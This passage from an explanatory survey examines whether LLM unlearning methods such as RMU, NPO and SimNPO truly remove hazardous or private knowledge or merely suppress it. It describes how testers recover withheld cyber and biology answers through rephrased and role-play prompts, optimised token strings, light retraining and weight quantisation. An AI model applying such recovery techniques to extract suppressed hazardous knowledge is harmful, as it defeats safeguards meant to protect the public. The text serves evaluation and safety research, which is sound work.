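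A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), reports tests of 23 unlearned models on WMDP-cyber, which has 1,987 four-option questions. In the usual test, the model picks a letter from A to D, and some of the models scored close to 25 per cent, as if they were guessing. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the texts of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still had the highest probability on most of the questions the model had got right before unlearning.

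The two tests can disagree because picking a letter takes an extra step. The model has to favour an answer, then find the letter beside it and produce that letter. An unlearning method can stop the model from producing the right letter without changing which answer it favours.

It's less clear that those 14 of the 23 models kept the knowledge. A right answer may sound more plausible than the wrong ones because it is more specific or uses the question's vocabulary. Suppose the original model got 1,000 questions right, and in 550 of them the right answer is also the most plausible-sounding one. A model with no knowledge of hacking would then rank the right answer first on most of the 1,000. Testing only questions that the original model got right makes this worse, because they are more likely to include questions that are easy to guess. Testing a model that had never trained on the material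 would show how big the effect is, but WMDP doesn't have one.

Shone and Dunlap have better evidence than the ranking because they also changed the models' internals and observed the effect on the answers. According to 凤凰网, they found two mechanisms, which correspond closely to the two places in the Lisbon example.

In some models, cybersecurity text acts like a trigger that disrupts the internal computation. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular kind of input sets off. The methods that look most successful on the usual letter test produce models of this kind. With two of these methods, K-FADE and CUT, unlearning had shifted the model's internal state in a common direction on cybersecurity questions. When Shone and Dunlap removed that direction, the share of questions with the right answer ranked first rose from 32–47 per cent to 72–84 per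 cent.

In other models, the answer seems to form partway through the network before the late layers suppress it. 凤凰网 includes in this group models trained with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, which is meant to survive later tampering with the weights. In these models, neurons that had been active on all kinds of text became 3 to 50 times as active, and up to several hundred times as active under TAR.

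In several of the unlearned models, Shone and Dunlap also restored a few dozen of the roughly 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning. Some of the suppressed correct answers then ranked first again.

The result from removing the direction is the more convincing of these. The direction is a single shift common to all the cybersecurity questions, so removing it can't give the model the answer to any particular question. Whatever the model then uses to pick the right answer must already have been in its weights. That need not always be hazardous knowledge, since the disruption may also have blocked ordinary computing knowledge or the ability to spot a plausible answer, and removing the direction would restore those too. But the ability to spot plausible answers seems unlikely to account for as much as 84 per cent on its own. If the percentages refer to the same questions as the count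 of 14, the K-FADE and CUT models were also among the nine that had passed the ranking test.

Restoring neurons is slightly weaker evidence, because the restored state comes from a model that can answer the questions and could itself contain part of an answer. A few dozen neurons can't hold the answers to hundreds of questions, but the news article reports only that some answers came back.

By comparison, removing a fact in the companion study took changes to between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of 18 test facts, 凤凰网 reports. When Shone and Dunlap interfered with the neurons involved in recalling that García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges, another famous Latin American writer, rather than refusing or producing gibberish. A model that never learned who wrote the book might well make the same guess. Neurons like the one for "John" make clean deletion hard,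 since switching it off to remove knowledge of the password cracker would also affect what the model knows about the Gospel.

### Neurons that push the answer down

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, had already tried to measure the difference between removing a fact and masking it. They use "neuron" more broadly, for any single number inside a layer, including the numbers that control attention. For each neuron, they multiply its value h by the slope of the answer's probability:

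influence = h × ∂P(answer)/∂h

A neuron with value 2 and a slope of 0.05 has an influence of +0.10, so it supports the answer. With a slope of −0.05, its influence is −0.10, and it works against the answer. Unlearning that removes a fact should shrink the positive influences, while unlearning that masks the fact can leave them unchanged and strengthen the negative ones.

Yang and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, using 664 questions about celebrities. The forget set F was 5 per cent of these, or about 33 questions. For most methods, the negative influences grew by more than the positive ones shrank. They call the neurons with new negative influence "spurious unlearning neurons". They looked most closely at gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on F with ordinary training on the retain set R. With this method, positive influence fell only in the last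 layers, and most of the new negative influence was in the part of attention that determines which tokens exchange information. So the model may still have the fact associated with the celebrity's name, but no longer move it to the position where the model produces the answer.

The influence score may be a poor guide to what would happen if a neuron were missing, because it is a slope that describes the effect of a tiny change in that neuron. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that relying on a single attribution method is a limitation. They found that some positive influences grew under gradient difference, which neither masking nor removal neatly explains. However, one bias in the method should work against their conclusion. When an answer's probability gets close to zero, all the slopes flatten, so both kinds of influence should shrink, and masking should look more like removal than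 it is.

They also applied the logit lens to each layer and checked whether the right answer had a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. In a model without the fact, this should happen about half the time. After unlearning with gradient difference, it happened only about 20 per cent of the time in layers 18 to 27. An observer who always picked the less probable answer would therefore be right about 80 per cent of the time, so the network clearly carries information about which answer is correct.

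The low score doesn't show that the original fact survived. Gradient difference trains the model on the right answers to make them less likely, which could teach "not Lisbon" to a model that never knew about Lisbon. Running the same unlearning on a retrained reference model would test this. If that model's score also fell to 0.2, the unlearning itself would explain the low score, and the score would not be evidence of leftover knowledge. It would still reveal what was in F.

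Yang and colleagues' own method, SSIUU, penalizes growth in negative influence. With it, the logit-lens score stayed near 0.5, and most of the forgotten answers were harder to recover by further training. This is some evidence that their distinction is real, despite the flaws in how they measure it.

### Letter scores and trained probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's internal state. Researchers train the probe on some examples and test it on others. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) tried probes on a model that had supposedly forgotten Harry Potter, and probing has since become a common way to look for hidden knowledge.

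Tests for withheld knowledge don't always find any. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) applied three tests to models unlearned on WMDP's biology questions, covering eight methods and three model families. The output score counts the letter the model writes, and gives 25 per cent, the value of a guess, for any question where the model writes something else. The logit score ignores the written answer and takes whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest logit. The third test used probes trained on the internal state at each layer.

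The base model, Zephyr-7B, answered 66.5 per cent of the questions correctly. After unlearning with either RMU or another method, ELM, the output score fell to about 30 per cent, but for different reasons. The RMU model gave a valid letter in only 40 per cent of its replies, and about 40 per cent of those were correct. The scoring counts the other 60 per cent of replies as 25 per cent correct, so the model's score is 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 25 = 31. The ELM model gave a valid letter in 90 per cent of its replies, and about 30 per cent of those were correct.

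If these models still contained the answers but failed to write a letter, the logit score should have been much higher than the output score. Jang and colleagues found that the two scores were closely correlated and that logits added little. They also recovered no meaningful information with probes after RMU. They take this as a sign that RMU and TAR remove knowledge robustly, though TAR also reduced the model's general ability somewhat.

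This result is evidence against the claim that unlearning methods only hide knowledge, and it seems to conflict with Shone and Dunlap's finding that TAR suppresses answers near the output. The disagreement may arise partly because the studies used different questions and models. Their scores also measure different things. Jang and colleagues compared the logits of four letters, so a model that can no longer match answers to letters fails their test as well as the ordinary one. Ranking the answer texts does not require this matching.

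The probe result has a different weakness. A probe reads the internal state that a particular prompt produces, not the weights. If unlearning has trained the model to disrupt its own computation whenever biology comes up, a probe will find nothing on biology questions even if the weights still carry the answers. This can happen with ELM. When Jang and colleagues added irrelevant text before the questions, the ELM model's accuracy rose to 57.3 per cent and the probes recovered the answers too, although the weights had not changed. No such change of prompt worked on RMU, which may mean that the knowledge was gone or that RMU's disruption is harder to avoid.

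A more flexible probe may also find more. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trains a decoder at each layer, starting from a copy of the unlearned model's own output stage. Each decoder learns to produce the answers to part of F and is tested on the rest. Across several methods on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, the paper concludes that the models mostly keep the information in their internal states, but the output stage stops responding to it. Writing out an answer is a harder test than choosing one of four options, so success is more informative. However, a decoder can also add knowledge from its own training. It might learn from the training questions that a group of authors tends to be Portuguese, and then do better on birthplaces it has never seen.

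### Measuring what two models have in common

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, ask a different question of the internal state. Their probes predict whether a text belongs to F, and don't try to recover what the text says. They then measure how much of this information the original model B and the unlearned model U have in common. Let Y be the label, in F or not in F, and let I stand for mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. The decomposition is

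I(Y; B, U) = only in B + only in U + shared + available only from both together

Unlearning has removed the information found only in B and left the shared information behind. Goel and colleagues estimate the shared information by training one probe on each model and forcing the two probes' predictions to agree. This estimate is a lower bound, so the true amount may be higher.

On TOFU, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they found the following. Forget quality is the p-value described earlier.

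| Model | Forget quality | Shared information, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Retrained reference | 1.00 | 0.002 |

One bit is enough to sort two equally large groups of texts without error. If mistakes are equally common in both groups, 0.41 bits corresponds to sorting about 86 per cent of texts correctly, 0.08 bits to about 67 per cent, and 0.002 bits to about 53 per cent. By TOFU's usual test, a model unlearned with gradient ascent is indistinguishable from a retrained one here, but its internal states still separate F from other text quite well. Results for Gemma and Qwen models were nearly the same.

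Goel and colleagues call the shared part "residual knowledge", but it is training influence rather than knowledge of facts. A model could have lost every fact about an author, including her birth in Lisbon, and still carry a recognisable trace of having trained on her biography. That trace matters for privacy, but it doesn't let anyone recover her birthplace. Still, shared information seems to go along with recoverability. Across the three model families, it correlated with the success of two attacks on the unlearned models at between 0.45 and 0.71, compared with 0.24 to 0.51 for a standard membership-inference attack.

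Without the retrained reference, we could not tell whether 0.08 bits is a lot. The reference's own near-zero value is slightly puzzling, though. One of their examples of a text outside F is a question about a retained author. If most texts outside F are like that, the reference has trained on them but not on the texts in F, and a probe should easily detect the difference in familiarity. The near-zero value may come from requiring agreement with the probe on the original model, which trained on both groups, in which case it is weaker evidence about the reference than it appears.

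RMU again performs best, as it did in the work of Jang and colleagues. The same doubt applies, because a method that scrambles internal states will do well on any test that measures them.

### A model that never learned the fact, and changes instead of readings

A probe can find information that the model never uses. An author's name can be a clue to her birthplace, so a probe may predict "Lisbon" from the internal states of a model that has never seen her biography. If a probe picks the right city out of four 60 per cent of the time in the unlearned model and 55 per cent in the retrained reference model, only the 5-point gap might reflect leftover knowledge. For a fair comparison, the researcher has to train a separate probe on the reference model in the same way. The same check works for tests that rank answer texts, since the reference model's results show how often the right text ranks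 first just because it is plausible.

This controls for guessing, but the model may still not use the information. To test whether it does, researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether the answer changes. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) did this fairly early, by restoring the original model's activations or weights in unlearned models.

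*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) combines both controls. Activation patching copies one layer's internal state from one model into another, which then finishes the computation. The study uses an original model, an unlearned model and a model trained only on R. It scores only the words that carry the fact, such as "Lisbon", because any model can predict the standard phrases around them.

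The choice of receiving model matters because a receiver that carries the fact can supply the answer from its own later layers, whatever the copied state contains. Suppose instead that the receiver is the retrained reference, which gives "Lisbon" a probability of 5 per cent. If a state copied from the unlearned model raises this to 60 per cent, and a state copied from another run of the reference doesn't, the unlearned model must have carried the fact up to that layer in a form that ordinary later layers can use. Ideally, *TULIP* would use a similar method to locate the point where an answer forms, passing the state through the remaining layers of an "oracle" model. No such model is available in practice, so it uses the logit lens instead.

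Even without a reference, a well-designed intervention can rule out many other explanations for recovered knowledge. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) estimates the internal shift that unlearning produces by comparing models on an auxiliary set of texts. Subtracting this shift from the unlearned model brought back part of the knowledge in the real F. The shift was calculated without the texts in F, so it's hard to see how it could have supplied the answers. Subtracting random noise instead recovered much less. A shift calculated from English text even recovered facts in other languages, particularly Chinese. The study reports the best result over a range of subtraction strengths, so it measures how much someone could extract from the model, not how much would leak in ordinary use.

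It is much harder to show that a fact is gone than to show that it remains. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) compares unlearning applied at different depths. After changes at layer 30, a logit lens still found the forgotten facts about as often as before. After changes at layers 9 and 16, recall of those facts at intermediate layers fell to 1.5 per cent in English and 1.2 per cent in Hindi, while recall of retained facts hardly moved. The paper concludes that the knowledge has left the model's internal representations. That may be right, and the intact recall of retained facts at least rules out general damage. But the results would look the same if the changes only disrupted recall when the forgotten topic came up, in which case the weights could still hold the facts. Testing prompts that don't trigger the disruption, or an intervention that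 cancels it, would help to distinguish disruption from erasure.

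## Can the withheld fact be recovered by rephrasing or light retraining?

A recovery test changes the prompt or the model slightly, for example by rephrasing the question or training the model a little further, and checks whether forgotten content returns. The tester doesn't need to know which layer blocks the content. If it returns, it must have been in the weights all along, unless the model guessed it or the test itself supplied it. Much of the disagreement over recovery results is about those two exceptions.

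### Asking in a different way

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on all of TOFU and then made it forget two of the dataset's fictional authors. They used NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO, which lowers the probability of the true answer and raises that of plausible substitutes. Forget quality ranged from 0.765 to 0.999.

A second language model then wrote prompts in eight styles for each of the 40 forgotten questions. Some prompts gave the tested model a role or claimed authority over it, and others turned the question into a hypothetical, a multiple-choice item or a text to complete. When a prompt failed, the second model reworded it and tried again. A third model, the judge, scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it revealed. Any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

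| Method | Forget quality | Leaks, all eight styles | Leaks, direct request | Leaks, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 77.5% | 47.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 80.0% | 45.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 82.5% | 70.0% |

For comparison, the reported leak rate for "the unprotected base model" is 87.5 per cent, so unlearning seems to have protected very little. Some of the leaks are certainly real. In one response, the NPO model reproduced word for word a 27-word sentence about how the professions of an author's parents had shaped his style, which no model could have guessed.

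The leak rates are still a poor estimate of how many facts survived. In the example that Gupta and colleagues present as representative, the SimNPO model names Kuwait City as the birthplace of the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. His surname means "the Kuwaiti", so a model that had never read his biography would probably give the same answer. The obvious control is to run the same prompts on the retrained reference model. Gupta and colleagues report no leak rate for it in the main text or the appendix, although forget quality can't be calculated without such a model.

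The paper also doesn't say which model leaked 87.5 per cent. Presumably it is the one trained on TOFU, before unlearning. But elsewhere the paper uses "base language model" for Llama before it was trained on TOFU, and if that model leaked 87.5 per cent, the test would be measuring only guesses and the judge's mistakes. This seems unlikely, though the text doesn't rule it out.

The judge makes mistakes. One of the study's authors checked ten responses by hand and agreed with the judge on seven. When asked about the author whose father was a florist and whose mother was a game developer, the SimNPO model answered "architect" and "journalist", and the judge gave this a leak score of 0.739. An RMU response that credited a novelist with programming textbooks scored 0.189, while a response that correctly disclosed the requested fact scored 0.190. Gupta and colleagues picked the ten cases to cover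 a range of behaviour, so seven out of ten isn't an estimate of the judge's accuracy. They also report that the judge's scores correlate strongly with ROUGE-L (r = 0.924), but this offers limited reassurance because ROUGE-L can also give wrong answers high scores. The architect-and-journalist answer matches 11 of the 14 words in the true one.

Retrying makes such errors more likely. If a wrong answer has a 30 per cent chance of scoring above 0.2, a model that has retained nothing of the fact still has a 76 per cent chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of scoring above 0.2 at least once in four independent attempts.

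Clever prompting also explains little of the result. The direct style starts with little more than the question and a request for a full factual answer, yet it leaked more than the eight-style average for three of the four methods. Either these models still answer ordinary questions about the forgotten authors, or the judge accepts many wrong answers. Scoring responses to the unaltered questions with the same judge would have helped to separate the two explanations. If the retrained reference leaked, say, 50 per cent under the same procedure, a model at 75 per cent would have kept about two thirds of the 37.5-point gap between the reference and the unprotected model, but if the reference leaked 70 per cent, it would have kept less than a third of a 17.5-point gap.

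Gupta and colleagues also translated the questions into seven languages and asked them directly. Only 2.95 per cent of the 1,116 responses leaked, but they counted a leak when ROUGE-L exceeded 0.3 instead of using the judge, so the figure isn't comparable with the others. The leak rate was 10 per cent for German under every method and zero for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. If the reference answers were in English, a correct answer in Arabic script would share almost no words with them and wouldn't count as a leak. It's hard to conclude anything from the low figure without a rate for the original model.

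### Retraining on other forgotten facts

Fine-tuning is a stronger test than prompting, but its results are harder to interpret. If someone trains an unlearned model on "she was born in Lisbon" and it then outputs "Lisbon", that is no evidence of leftover knowledge, because any model would do the same after that training. Counting the training steps needed to bring the answer back helps a little, but nobody knows how low the count must be to indicate that the model still had the fact.

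Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this problem by randomly splitting the facts to be unlearned into two groups, T and V. The developer unlearns both groups, then the tester retrains the model on T and asks about V. The facts have to be independent, so that knowing everything in T doesn't help anyone guess V. In one of their datasets, for example, Aidan Li was born in 1965 and Alla Nelles in 1936, and neither year gives any clue to the other.

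If unlearning has only taught the model to hold back facts of this sort, retraining on T should undo the habit, and the answers in V should come back too. If the facts in V are gone from the weights, then retraining on T can't supply them. Deeb and Roger express the goal with mutual information. Let Y be the answer to a question and W the weights after unlearning. Removal is complete when

I(W; Y) = 0

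If unlearning had fully removed the year the World Health Organization was founded, the unlearned weights would be the same, apart from the randomness of training, had the founding year been 1949 instead of 1948. High accuracy on one set of withheld facts, V, after retraining on a separate set, T, shows that the unlearned weights still contained information about the facts in V.

They ran the test mainly on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, with 628 questions in T and 157 in V. Three datasets covered things the model had learned in its original training: the years of twentieth-century events, exam questions from MMLU, and WMDP. They cut the biology and cyber parts of WMDP from 3,260 questions to 785, to get rid of near-duplicates and questions that test a skill. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, each at a strength that cost the model no more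 than 5 per cent of its accuracy on retained material. Their summary figure is

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

The recovery rate was at least 88 per cent for every method on all three datasets. This somewhat overstates the attack's success, because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scores 60 per cent, a recovery rate of 88 per cent means that the unlearned model scores about 53 per cent after the attack. Guessing alone would score 25 per cent, which is already a recovery rate of 42 per cent. Counting only accuracy above chance, the recovery rate in this example is about 80 per cent, which is still most of the knowledge.

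The fourth dataset consisted of random birthdays, which Deeb and Roger first had to teach the model by fine-tuning. This let them also test a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, which they couldn't do with the other datasets. After training on T, that model reached 31.2 per cent at best on V, so the retraining itself taught it almost nothing about V. The unlearning results also differed from those on the other datasets. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and training on wrong answers had rates below 35 per cent, about what a model without the information would get if the original knew nearly all the birthdays. In an earlier version of the paper, retraining had recovered these facts as well. A reviewer's question then led Deeb and Roger to discover that some names appeared twice with different birthdays, and the recovery largely disappeared once they fixed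 this.

The birthdays result matters for TOFU and MUSE, which also add their facts by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. If so, a method could remove a TOFU biography and still fail to remove anything the model learned in its original training. However, they tested only one dataset of facts added by fine-tuning.

They also checked that the test can detect hidden facts. They taught a model the birthdays by updating only the first half of its layers, then ran the unlearning on only the second half, so the facts had to remain. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell from 98 to 35 per cent, and retraining on T raised it to 83.

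These experiments also help explain why Jang and colleagues' prompts and probes recovered nothing after RMU. When Deeb and Roger retrained the Zephyr model that RMU's creators released, most of the lost accuracy returned, so RMU had probably blocked the knowledge rather than removed it.

Deeb and Roger point out two limits of this design. A low score doesn't prove removal, because a method might hide each fact in a different place, so that recovering the facts in T would not recover those in V. The test also doesn't work for skills, because an ability like writing code can't be split into two halves such that practising one teaches nothing about the other.

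### Why retraining works, and which methods resist it

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) offers an explanation for why retraining can recover unlearned facts. Unlearning can make "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is" by removing the fact, but also by weakening the model's grasp of what "capital" means. In a small Llama model, the update that unlearned this sentence disrupted "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84 per cent as strongly as the target sentence. Most of what unlearning breaks is therefore representations that many facts share. An attacker's training data uses the same representations even if it contains none of the forgotten facts, so training on it repairs them and the model can recall those facts again.

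Their own experiments fit this. Unlearning done before the model's loss on retained text had risen by 0.1 per cent mostly survived a later attack, while later unlearning could usually be reversed. Their method, CIR, therefore removes the most common directions from the model's internal signals before calculating each update, leaving mainly what is specific to the fact.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, give a similar account with some mathematics. They sort the directions in the model's internal states by how much the states vary along them. Unlearning mostly changes the few directions with the most variation. Under simplifying assumptions, the share of the change along direction k that retraining reverses is roughly

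1 − e^(−c·v·t)

where v is the variance along that direction, t is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If c·v·t is 3 for a dominant direction, retraining reverses 95 per cent of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses 3 per cent. Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), therefore pushes the unlearning into the low-variance directions.

They ran Deeb and Roger's test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. "MLP breaking", a loss that Sondej and Yang introduced, changes the outputs of the model's neuron layers. These are the results on WMDP's cybersecurity questions:

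| Method | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after retraining on T | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 57.6 (no unlearning or retraining) | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| RMU with CIR | 28.0 | 50.5 | 64.1 |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

Retraining restored about 90 per cent of the accuracy that RMU had removed, but only 18 per cent of what the best combination had removed. On biology, retraining raised the best combination's score from 22.8 to 26.4, barely above chance, compared with 64.0 for the original model. This is large progress in about two years, with almost no loss of general ability.

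It is harder to say whether the facts are gone. MCU pushes its changes into directions specific to individual texts, which comes close to the case where Deeb and Roger expect their test to fail because each fact is hidden separately. Xiao and colleagues attribute MCU's robustness to the same property. An attacker who has only T can't recover V this way, which is useful in itself, but a different kind of attack might still succeed. Xiao and colleagues leave prompts and quantisation to future work.

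*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) applies unlearning to one model and then trains a second model to imitate the first one's outputs. The second model resists relearning much better than the first. Intuitively, facts that never appear in the first model's outputs can't reach the second. The method requires another round of training, and the result depends on how well the first model separates what it should forget from what it should keep.

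### Training on something unrelated

If retraining works by repairing machinery that many facts share, it should work without using any of the forgotten facts. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an example from Łucki and colleagues. A model unlearned with RMU answered 29.9 per cent of WMDP's biology questions correctly. After fine-tuning on five samples from the retain set, which covers knowledge the model was meant to keep, it answered 62.4 per cent correctly, compared with 64.4 per cent before unlearning.

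Yang and colleagues tested both kinds of retraining on models that had unlearned the answers to a set of questions about celebrities. The models began at 0 per cent accuracy on these questions. Retraining on a tenth of them, about three questions, raised accuracy on the others to over 60 per cent in the worst case. Retraining on a thousand ordinary instruction-following examples, with nothing about the celebrities, also brought back some of the forgotten answers in most of the models.

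People who download an open model routinely fine-tune it for their own purposes, which could restore the withheld fact by accident. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* reports a related explanation for NPO, which is that training leaves the model at a sharp minimum of its loss, where even a small change to the weights raises the loss a lot. Almost any further training could then undo the unlearning.

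A small informal experiment retrained six unlearned versions of Llama 3 on unrelated school mathematics problems. The RMU model's score on WMDP biology rose from 28 to 70 per cent, close to the original model's 73, while its MMLU score fell slightly. The gradient-difference model's biology score rose from 26 to 54 per cent, but its MMLU score also rose, from 25 to 55. Unlearning had damaged that model's general abilities and the retraining repaired them, so its biology gain is weak evidence that it had retained biology knowledge in particular.

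### Rounding the weights

Developers often quantise a model so that it fits on cheaper hardware. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (a different group from the one behind NPO), found that this alone can reverse unlearning. For a weight w and N bits, the rounded value is

Δ · round(w/Δ), with Δ = (largest absolute weight in the group) / 2^(N−1)

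Suppose the largest weight is 200. The rounding step Δ is then 25 with 4 bits and about 1.56 with 8 bits. If unlearning moves a weight from 30 to 33, both values round to 25 at 4 bits, and the change disappears. At 8 bits, they round to 29.7 and 32.8, so the change survives. Unlearning methods use small updates to protect the model's other abilities, so many of these changes disappear in rounding. The quantised unlearned model ends up close to a quantised copy of the original.

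Averaged over the methods that include a retain term, the unlearned models kept 21 per cent of the knowledge they should have lost at full precision and 83 per cent after 4-bit quantisation. Using 8 bits made little difference. These are scores from MUSE's Harry Potter task for continuing passages from the books word for word:

| Model | Full precision | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.8 | 85.3 |
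| Retrained reference | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| NPO with a retain term | 12.4 | 70.9 |

The row for the retrained reference makes this result convincing. Rounding uses no text from the books, so it can't teach the model anything about them, and the reference's results stay the same. Both unlearned models look slightly better than the reference at full precision, but after rounding they are far closer to the original model.

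Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent this by making much larger updates to a few parts of the network. With gradient ascent and one kind of retain term, the passages then stayed forgotten at 4 bits, but the model's score on a truthfulness test fell to nearly zero. The larger updates did much less damage with NPO. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports four forget scores for MUSE. After 4-bit quantisation, SimNPO got worse on all four, going from 0 to 71 on one of them, while RMU's scores all fell. RMU therefore passes this test despite doing so badly against retraining, and a developer who ran only one of the two tests could easily misjudge it.

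### When the test supplies the answer

Feng and colleagues, three of whom had helped create TOFU, argue that many recovery results don't distinguish old knowledge from new. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on questions about other invented authors improved significantly. Phi-1.5 had no knowledge of these authors to recover, so it must have picked up regularities in how GPT-4 writes biographies or in how the right options differ from the wrong ones. An unlearned model would pick these up too, and a tester would record the improvement as recovered knowledge.

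This is a serious objection to relearning tests on TOFU. It is much weaker against Deeb and Roger's birthdays dataset, where they ran this check and the untrained model stayed near chance. For their other three datasets, they had no model that had never seen the facts, so the argument depends on how carefully they chose the questions. Sondej and Yang found some signs of a problem in WMDP. They examined 28 cybersecurity questions after an attack. The right answer was the longest option in 52 per cent of the 21 questions on which accuracy had risen, against 14 per cent of the other seven. With so few questions, this is only a hint that retraining may partly teach a model to pick the longest option.

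Prompts can also carry information. Some attacks use an optimiser to search for a string of tokens that makes the model answer when placed before any question. Feng and colleagues calculate that a 100-token string from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits. Getting 55 per cent of some 1,300 four-option questions right takes about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits, so the string could in principle contain the answers.

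A string long enough to hold the answers doesn't necessarily contain them. In the attack they discuss, the string was optimised on fewer than ten questions, and it's hard to see how the answers to the other 1,290 would get into it except through the model. Their follow-up experiment doesn't quite settle this. A string optimised on a copy of a small Llama model raised the original model's score from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent, but they had first trained that copy on the whole test, so the string could have picked up the answers from the copy.

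Their other finding, which seems more damaging, is that an unlearned model with such a string in place picked the right letter on 53.9 per cent of the biology questions but wrote out the right answer on only 26.3 per cent. Fine-tuning attacks showed a similar split, particularly on models unlearned with NPO. Accuracy returned when the score used the letter, but mostly didn't when it used the answer text. Shone and Dunlap saw the reverse in unlearned models tested without such strings or fine-tuning, where ranking the answer texts revealed knowledge that didn't show in the letter choices. A recovery test that uses only one format could therefore overestimate or underestimate the knowledge that remains.

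The informal Llama 3 experiment supports the same conclusion. Removing a direction from the internal state, much as Shone and Dunlap did, nearly doubled the RMU model's biology score. But when the model had to explain the answers it now got right, only 40 per cent of the explanations supported them. For a variant of RMU, the figure was 47 per cent. The other explanations contradicted the chosen answer or were irrelevant to it. The samples were small, and false recovery accounts for only part of the shortfall, because the unlearned models also reason badly about biology in general. On questions they had answered correctly both before and after the change, only 63 and 60 per cent of the explanations, respectively, supported the answer. Perhaps two thirds to three quarters of the recovered answers were as sound as the models' other correct answers.

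### What WMDP++ adds

Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, build recovery into the benchmark itself. Their WMDP++ keeps the WMDP questions and adds two scores. One is the highest accuracy that any of several prompt attacks achieves. The other is accuracy on 100 safe questions per subject that lie close to the hazardous material. GPT-5.2 wrote these, and a human expert checked the cybersecurity ones but not the biology ones. For biology, with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the results in per cent were:

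| Method | Plain questions | Highest under attack | Nearby safe questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.1 | – | 100 |
| RMU | 25.0 | 28.1 | 26 |
| ELM | 33.2 | 49.1 | 48 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 54.2 | 36 |
| SimNPO | 26.1 | 60.1 | 29 |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4 | 62.5 | 38 |

RMU and SimNPO score almost the same on plain questions but differ by more than 30 points under attack. Diamant and colleagues take this as evidence that RMU erases robustly. But the last column shows that the RMU model gets only 26 per cent on safe biology questions, all of which the original model answered correctly, and guessing would give 25. It seems to have lost the ability to answer any questions about this part of biology, so there is little for a prompt to bring out. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as a general pattern, in which methods tend to either leave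 knowledge recoverable or destroy too much. RMU may not even have destroyed the knowledge, because it fails retraining tests, which WMDP++ does not include.

The attack score is the highest accuracy under any attack, but it leaves out the plain prompt, which a true worst case would include. This is why Zephyr-7B after SimNPO scored 41.4 per cent under attack but 45.6 per cent on plain questions. The strongest attack was usually the optimised string, so the doubts of Feng and colleagues about letters and written answers apply here too. ELM on Zephyr was an exception. A conversation over several turns, with no access to the weights, doubled its score from 26.6 to 54.1 per cent, and putting ordinary biology questions and answers before the test question raised it to 55.8 per cent. Jang and colleagues had seen almost the same jump with irrelevant text.

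Diamant and colleagues dropped one attack, in which a language model wrote a lead-in for each question, because the lead-ins repeatedly revealed the answer. They could catch lead-ins that stated the answer outright, but not those that only hinted at it, for instance by mentioning the process the question was about. Gupta and colleagues also used a language model to write and reword their prompts. That model had not been trained on TOFU, so it couldn't have learned the answers, but their judge accepted the wrong professions for an author's parents and would be unlikely to detect a hint.

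## Can a model still reason from a fact it will not state?

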